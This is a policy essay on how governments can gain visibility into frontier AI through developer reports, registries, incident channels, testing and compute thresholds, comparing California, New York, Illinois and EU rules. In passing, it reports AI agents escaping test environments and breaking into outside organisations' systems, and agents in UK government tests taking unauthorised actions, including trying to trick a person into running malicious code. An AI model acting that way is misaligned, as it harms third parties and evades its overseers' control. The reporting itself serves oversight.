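# Reporting, registration and testing: building government visibility into AI before deciding how to regulate it

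## Why build visibility before deciding on restrictions

Visibility infrastructure is the reports, registries, incident channels and testing capacity that a government uses to learn what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are building and what goes wrong. Since 2021, some policy researchers have proposed that governments build this infrastructure before deciding whether to restrict AI development. Parts of the idea have become law in California, New York and the European Union, but officials still learn about the most capable AI systems mostly from what their developers choose to disclose.

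Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 illustrate the delay. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three intrusions into outside organisations, the earliest in April. It published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

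Anthropic held the logs for about three months before it checked them for intrusions, and it checked because a competitor had gone public. A law requiring it to report known incidents would have produced no reports in April, because Anthropic did not yet know of any. Developers still have better access than governments, since they hold the logs and the models and employ the people who can read them. The European Commission faced this problem in the autumn. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes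 loom* (2026).

### Training compute and frontier developers

Most of the proposals aim at a handful of companies, and many pick them out by a number. An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable values, its parameters. To train it, a developer has computers work through text or other data and nudge those values, step by step, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

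training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand specialised chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 17 days to do this.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law draws that boundary differently, often with a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP. A 2023 British government white paper called compute much easier to assess than data or talent, as Mulani and Whittlestone note in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can afterwards run on a few. Inspectors can find a site with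 that many chips, but they would have a much harder time finding every machine that runs the finished model.

### The four parts

A developer report is a document that a company files with an authority, on a schedule or when a particular event occurs. Companies use some models in-house, often to speed up their own AI research, and outsiders may never see them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that a report on such a model cover its capabilities, its internal uses, the safety measures around it and the people responsible for it.

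A registry is an official list of models or computing clusters, with their owners and other key facts. An entry for a cluster might give the number and type of its chips, how they connect, where they are and who operates them. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted those details for each large training run, and a registry would keep them in one place and up to date. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, so a short list could cover most AI computing power.

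An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused harm, escaped its developer's control, was stolen or was misused. For example, if OpenAI had notified a regulator on 20 July, when it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, that notice would have been an incident report.

Testing capacity is the staff, model access, secure computers and methods that a government needs to evaluate a model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has some of this capacity, found in August 2026 that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Of the four parts, only testing lets officials discover something the developer has not already written down.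 Mulani and Whittlestone argue that testing does not replace the reports, because developers run evaluations that a government may lack the skill to repeat, and because a report can arrive before the model is finished.

### Where informing ends and restricting begins

A law that only requires information lets a developer go ahead once it has filed everything required, truthfully and on time, whatever the filing contains. The law becomes a restriction if permission depends on the filing's contents or on the model meeting some standard.

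Licensing, mandatory safety standards and bans are all clearly restrictions, and each has been proposed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which companies need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would require models to meet government safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both. Barnett analyses an international ban, under which states would prohibit any training run above a fixed amount of compute. Real bills mix the categories, so the test works better on single provisions than on whole laws. For example, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block dangerous models.

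A duty to notify the state before a training run is harder to place. In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government to ask developers to tell it when they begin large runs. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted more warning, ideally a report at least a month before training and another a month before release, though their scheme was voluntary.

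A filing requirement restricts nothing if a company can file in the morning and start training in the afternoon. With a compulsory one-month wait, a company that decided on 1 March to train a model could not begin until April, however harmless the model. The wait might seldom delay anyone, because developers plan and budget their computing well in advance, but it would delay a company that changed its plans. This is still a reporting rule, though only just, because it slightly restricts when a company can train a model but not what model it can train. If an official can use the month to refuse permission, the rule becomes a licensing requirement in effect, because the developer can proceed only if the official does not object.

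Even carefully drafted reporting rules can raise concerns. An official who knows about a training run in advance can use existing powers to pressure the company. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that developers might stop running tests that could reveal risks if they had to report the results to the government. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, perhaps including protection from liability. Barnett writes that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI development is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. He presents this as a reason to build the infrastructure, but someone who fears a halt can take it as a reason to oppose building it.

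### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The original proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), was milder than most of this. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. They compared this with inflation, which governments track with a statistic rather than by calling a meeting. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean doing so continually, so that changes show up.

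Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and the progress of research. For systems in use, they could build on earlier audits. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial face-analysis products performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Those audits were periodic, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. For research, governments would track which fields attract papers, how fast scores rise on standard tests, how much computing power and data go into new systems, and how mature the technology is in areas they care about, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. In language models, more computing power went with greater potential for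 benefit and harm, so knowing where large amounts were in use would give a government early warning of who was likely to build the most capable systems.

Governments would set the aims and keep control of the core datasets and tools, while universities and contractors did part of the work. The scheme could range from extra money for teams in existing agencies to a new department. The proposal recommended starting with pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need, to avoid creating a measurement office whose output never reached the people making decisions.

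They claimed that visibility would let officials check whether products comply with the law and publish rankings that push companies to compete on fairness or energy use. Officials could also compare their country with others, direct research money better, and get warning of new capabilities before they appear in products. They thought the largest gain might be an indirect one, a body of public servants who understand the technology. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that the state lacked the tools to address, surprised legislators would write hurried and ill-informed laws, and private money would fund measurement schemes that suited narrow commercial interests.

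Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they did not want governments to have privileged access to corporate information. A government would generally see what an ordinary customer could, with some room for confidential exchanges about security threats. That was workable while developers published a good deal, and one could estimate the compute behind a system from the paper about it. But in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Both the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mulani and Whittlestone point to this episode. Outside observation was no longer enough, and the later proposals ask companies directly for what they have stopped publishing.

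The 2021 paper's influence on policy is easier to trace in Britain than in the United States. The British white paper of 2023 raised the possibility of statutory reporting for models over a certain size, and the same year three leading developers pledged to give the government early access to their models. Whittlestone co-wrote the pilot scheme meant to make that pledge concrete, and the Ada Lovelace Institute took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from the 2021 paper. In those years Britain mainly built a testing body, now the AI Security Institute. In the United States reporting duties came first, through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and then through state law. In SB 53, California's legislature found that voluntary disclosure by developers had been uneven, so the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026),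 a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the finding. Congress took up the subject in July 2026 with the original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The argument in outline

The case for building visibility first rests on four premises.

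1. Any later rule needs the information. A licensing office has to know who is training what, and a legislature that decides to leave the industry alone needs some grounds for doing so.
2. Collecting it takes years. A government must hire specialists, develop methods and win enough trust to receive secrets. Monitoring also depends on repetition, and nobody can go back and take last year's measurements.
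3. It costs little. Developers already run evaluations and budget their compute, as Mulani and Whittlestone observe, and their pilot called for a staff of three. Barnett, whose measures go much further, also puts the present cost as relatively small.
4. It commits no one to a particular rule. The same reports could support a licence, a liability law, a research subsidy or a decision to do nothing.

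Governments have a reason to start early if they will need information about AI and it takes a long time to assemble. If collecting it also costs little and leaves later policy choices open, an early start does little damage even if no rule ever follows. Some supporters add that this conclusion holds whether AI able to transform the economy arrives within a year or in several decades. Each premise can be rejected separately. Someone who thinks a government could assemble the information in a few months can wait for a clearer need. Someone who thinks reporting leads to restriction has grounds to oppose the first reporting law as strongly as an eventual ban.

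### Three positions

Those who think visibility should come first accept all four premises. The original FRONTIER Act came close to their view, though it also required audits and risk-management frameworks, which went beyond pure information-gathering. Barnett shares much of the reasoning but argues that governments should act soon to keep the ability to stop, because nobody may be able to tell when a "point of no return" has passed.

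Supporters of immediate binding rules, including the sponsors of the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, also want this information. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. But these supporters object to waiting for the information before setting standards, because they think incidents like those of 2026 already justify standards and a report does not stop a dangerous release. In practice, the two camps are closer than they sound. Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt development would come almost at once. Much of that time would have to go into building the capacity that the visibility-first camp also wants.

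The third position, that the law should impose no new duties, is close to that of the White House. At the end of September 2026 six companies signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as keeping to self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January. But Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This means a company can have to seek approval even when the law imposes no new duty.

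## What developers report and when

A reporting law has to specify which facts companies must report. Legislators can choose these facts by working backwards from the decisions officials might face. A government might want to delay a model's release, order a developer to strengthen its security, or prepare hospitals and banks for new kinds of misuse. Officials would need different facts at different times to make each of these decisions.

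### Three decisions and the facts they need

An official deciding whether to delay a release needs to know which dangerous tasks the model can do, how hard the testers tried to draw out those abilities, and which safeguards the product will have. The test results must come from the version that customers will get. The official also needs to know whether the model's weights (its trained parameters) will be released, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials need all this weeks before launch to have time to read it, ask questions and perhaps repeat a test.

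An order to improve security has to come earlier still, because thieves can copy a model months before its release and a company cannot overhaul its defences in a week. The official needs to know where the weights are, who can reach them, which attackers the defences could stop, and roughly how capable the model will be. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes much of this in a sample cybersecurity report, along with the cloud providers and physical data centres used for a training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. According to Belfield, no company at the time reached level three, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

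Preparing public services depends more on when an ability becomes widespread than on any single model. A health ministry would want to know how much more a model helps someone make a pathogen than existing tools do, and how soon many people will have access to that help. Kolt and colleagues' sample biosecurity report covers the first point, along with who ran the tests and how users had tried to misuse the model. Rough answers are good enough if they come months ahead, but confidentiality rules must let officials pass them on to services such as hospitals.

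### Five points at which a report can fall due

Before training, a developer can report the computing power, data and site it plans to use and the capabilities it expects. Belfield proposes making this notice, called prenotification, compulsory. Regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, Belfield writes, but developers often discover these only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the model. Computing power is a cruder measure, but a company knows it in advance. The burden would be light because few companies can carry out such training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, make large concentrations of chips less important.

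Belfield also expects prenotification to lead to stricter requirements. Regulators might next require developers to submit a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do, and eventually license runs, approving each one in advance as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield supports reporting but shares its critics' expectation that it will be the first step towards restriction.

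An early report exposes the size and timing of a developer's next model, which rivals would like to know, and its forecasts of the model's capabilities may be wrong. None of the three American state laws described below requires an early report. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, not the training run. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an early report, because a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's compute threshold or of learning that it will. The company can learn this before training starts.

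During training, a developer can test intermediate versions and report surprises, such as a hacking ability that appears earlier than forecast. Security officials would value the warning, but a low score halfway through may falsely reassure them, because later training often adds abilities. Frequent filings also take time from the staff who run the tests. Current laws mostly leave this stage to the companies.

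Officials may first learn of a finished model from a report on its internal use, which can also show whether the model has evaded oversight inside the company. Filing the report need not delay anything, but it reveals an unreleased product, so the state laws make these filings confidential.

If officials want to be able to delay a launch, a report some weeks before release is the most useful. By then the developer has a nearly final model and most of its test results. But developers often adjust a model until the last days, so they would have to either report on an earlier version or wait to release the finished one. Officials could accept a draft report and require a list of later changes.

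After release, the company can see how people use the model. Kolt and colleagues propose that the company report usage trends to governments, which would help public services prepare. Such reports can intrude on users' privacy unless the company aggregates the data, and they come too late to stop the spread of downloadable weights.

Kolt and colleagues do not settle when developers should have to report. A law could require a report a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, though they think that level may be harder to define. A deadline tied to release is easier to enforce, but a capability trigger would cover a dangerous model that a company never intends to release.

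### What four sets of rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires three kinds of document from large frontier developers. The first is a published framework describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

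The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, which the company publishes before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It includes routine details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A company can include all this in its system card, the document about a model's abilities and tests that many developers already publish at launch.

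The third is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Suppose a company that files at the end of each quarter assesses the risks of a new in-house model in January and releases the model on 10 March. The state might not receive the summary until 31 March, three weeks after the public release. Under SB 53's schedule, officials can learn a good deal about how a company works but may get no warning before a launch.

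New York has since moved towards California's model, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, requires the same three documents but strengthens some of the wording. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, rather than how it "approaches" the topic, as in California. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-month schedule. That office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for an earlier report without a new statute.

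Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual outside audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a state AI law. California's duties already apply. New York's begin in January 2027, as do most of Illinois's, but the Illinois framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

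The regulator receives more documentation under the EU's rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has a Safety and Security chapter for models that pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site, explains that a company can show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its framework and a separate report on each model. The model report covers the evaluations and safeguards, explains why the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, and lists the conditions that would overturn that judgement. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish within 15 business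 days. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

| Rules | Public documents | Confidential reports | Outside check | Channel for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report by release | Internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Optional; developer discloses its extent | Attorney General, federal authorities, anonymous internal process |
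| New York RAISE | As in California | Internal-use summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional; developer discloses its extent | None in the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Internal-use summaries to the Emergency Management Agency | Annual independent audit | As in California, plus the agency |
| EU Code | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and model reports to the AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Protection for staff who report risks |

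Because the rules overlap, complying with more than one takes less extra work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, so a company could build one framework for both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine require developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. They differ on which companies, models and risks to cover, with no clear agreement on whether outsiders must evaluate a model.

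### Who can read the reports

Public reports let researchers compare companies, customers ask about omissions, and reporters notice broken promises. But competitors and attackers read them too, so companies leave information out. All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to send that text to the state.

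Confidential filings can be franker, but few people will check them. Californian developers submit theirs to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website. The California Legislature exempted the internal-use summaries from public-records requests and limited access to staff with a specific need to know. It also allowed Cal OES to send incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's equivalent clause covers them, so if a summary showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the New York office would have clear authority to tell the agencies that protect the grid.

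Kolt and colleagues propose several levels of access, with government seeing everything, including details of training. Other developers and vetted outside experts would see information about risks and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they contributed their own. A company that found a way around a common safeguard could warn its rivals without revealing how it built its model. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

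Even when reports are confidential, a company may hold back for fear that a candid risk assessment will become evidence in a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues share Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that reporting duties could discourage testing, and they suggest safe harbours from liability like those in environmental and financial law. SB 53 offers little such protection. It excuses an inaccurate statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but leaves other legal liability in place.

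### How false reports come to light

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can enforce the ban only if it finds out that a statement is false, but the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company's records or models. The office can compare a confidential summary with the published documents, but this would miss a false statement repeated in both. EU officials are better placed to detect false statements because the EU's code calls for random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations, which let them see what a model did. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand further information or access to the model.

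An auditor can do some of this checking for a state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe material deviations from the law, assess internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

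The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the reporting section of the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the records and find that nobody ran the test. If the developer promised only to "consider" such a test, the auditor may find no violation. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the section stops it from hiring another firm after an unwelcome report.

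Two other states considered requiring audits but decided against it. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 53* page (2025), would have required annual audits from 2030. According to CSIS, New York's original bill also required third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

Employees may know things that an auditor never thinks to ask about. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone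 who uses it, and share the complaints each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the complaint.

The protection helps employees who sue over retaliation. They have to show only that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. But the protection is narrowly defined, so a salesperson who learns that a published risk report is false has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, a gap that CSIS also notes.

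The penalties are small for the companies involved. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws define large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public finding that a company lied about safety might hurt it more, but that too depends on someone discovering the lie.

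### What a weak report looks like

A truthful report can still give officials very little information. For example, "We will pause deployment if risks become unacceptable" doesn't specify a measurement, a decision-maker or a deadline. A more useful commitment would specify the test, the score that counts as dangerous, the safeguard required at that score, and the person with authority to stop the release, so that an auditor could check whether the company kept its word. However, SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments.

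*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The criteria draw on risk management in other industries, so low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. But the threefold gap is harder to excuse, because a company could close it by copying its peers.

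Those scores predate SB 53's entry into force. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. The prospect of legal duties seems so far to have lengthened the frameworks more than it has strengthened the companies' commitments.

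Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law itself for securing disclosure of intent rather than verified compliance. This is slightly too harsh, because a company that ignores its framework breaks the law, but in California nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows the framework.

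Even a detailed report can cover a different model from the one customers are using. In early 2026 Google launched an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that when its reporters asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, customers used the new model for a week while the published evaluation covered only its predecessor.

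SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial under its own framework. A regulator could partly address this by requiring each report to identify the exact version tested, the version released and every change between them. New York's office could consider such a requirement under its rulemaking power, but SB 53 gives California's office no comparable power to add to what the reports must contain.

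## Who must report, who is exempt and what it costs

These laws require very few companies to report. A coverage threshold determines which developers or models are subject to the reporting duty. Legislators can base it on training compute, company size or a model's demonstrated capabilities, or they can let officials name particular models.

### Four ways to draw the line

California, New York and Illinois all start with training compute when deciding whom their laws cover. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties on technical documentation and copyright begin at 10²³. As Belfield noted, a company knows in advance how much compute it will use, but compute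 is a crude measure of danger, and better training methods gradually make it cruder.

The three states then sort frontier developers by revenue. A company that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must produce the frameworks, risk summaries and internal-use reports described above. A smaller frontier developer must file incident reports and publish a short transparency report with only the routine details. An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 doesn't count as large until 2029.

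President Biden's 2023 executive order included a capability test. It covered a model with at least tens of billions of parameters if the model performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as substantially helping non-experts to make biological weapons, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Adding safeguards to the finished product did not exempt a model. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024) but never brought it into force.

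A capability test measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does but, as Belfield warned, often can't be run until after training. A company that has to report only if its tests reveal a danger also has a reason to test less rigorously. The proposed rule's actual trigger was compute, at 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, and the department planned a separate survey. Lawmakers can make a compute threshold reflect some of what is known about danger by lowering it for risky subjects.

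Designation lets officials cover models that a numerical threshold misses. The EU's AI Office can place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the top tier. It can consider factors such as the size of the training data, test results and the number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one marker of wide reach. A scientific panel can alert the office to models the threshold has missed. But officials can designate a model only if they already know enough about it. California considered letting its Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead.

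### Where a model falls

The usual approximation, six times parameters times training tokens, shows what these numbers mean. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active ones. For a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That model just crosses the American line. The other rows below use invented but plausible models.

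| Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below both lines | Not covered |
| Start-up with a mid-sized model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Well-funded challenger | 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Heaviest duties | Not covered |
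| Frontier start-up, revenue $20 million | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties | Short report and incident reports |
| Frontier company, revenue $20 billion | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties | Full duties |

The state laws count the computing used in the first training run plus any that the developer later spends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A model with 900 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens initially takes about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold, but another 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would take it over. A company that wants to stay exempt therefore has to keep a running total. Once it has crossed the threshold with a model, it stays covered for that model even if its later computing falls below the threshold, according to a compliance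 guide, JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

### How many companies and models

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used to train notable models, listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By this count, the American threshold of 10²⁶ covers three models from two companies, and the European threshold of 10²⁵ covers about eighteen.

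Two companies is probably too low an estimate. Developers now rarely publish how much compute they use, so Epoch has to estimate it, and the later stages of training, which the state laws include, are hard to estimate from outside. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also expanded their safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests they expected some of the new rules to apply to them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, still puts the number of covered companies at only a few, but warns that the number could rise quickly by 2030.

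The Commerce Department estimated more vaguely, in September 2024, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters combined. It had sent known developers a compulsory survey eight months earlier, so either the survey left it unsure or it did not want to publish a precise figure. It did say that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

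### What the exemptions leave out

Small firms get most of their relief from the thresholds themselves, so governments receive no information about cheap models, however capable. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A small model for designing proteins, for example, could matter more to a health ministry than a large chatbot. An early version of New York's bill covered some cheaper models by including those made through distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Lawmakers dropped the provision, and CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique.

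The civil fines in all three state laws for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers, those above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue, have lighter duties, and the acts set no fine for ignoring them.

Only New York exempts universities. The New York State Senate's text excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared research computers. California and Illinois have no such exemption, and the Commerce proposal expressly allowed "company" to include academic institutions. Little goes unreported because of New York's exemption at present, since hardly any university can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. More would go unreported if a public research cluster grew large enough to train frontier models.

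The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Making a model available for copying or modification counts as "deploying" it, so a developer that publishes the weights must also produce a transparency report. But someone who later modifies the model may not be covered. New York defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used the required amount of computing, or intends to. A start-up could therefore download a model above that threshold, use a thousandth of the original computing to make it better at hacking, and file nothing. The EU imposes light transparency duties on some developers who modify models, but it excuses open-source models from some documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

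The state laws only partly cover national security work. They exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's framework need not address harm from, for example, a lawful military cyber operation that uses its model. In New York and Illinois, only nongovernmental bodies can be developers, so the laws don't cover models that a government trains itself. State officials would have little means of supervising national security work anyway, but a federal reporting system could cover it through staff with security clearances. The Commerce proposal was based on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, and treated military uses as a main reason to collect the information.

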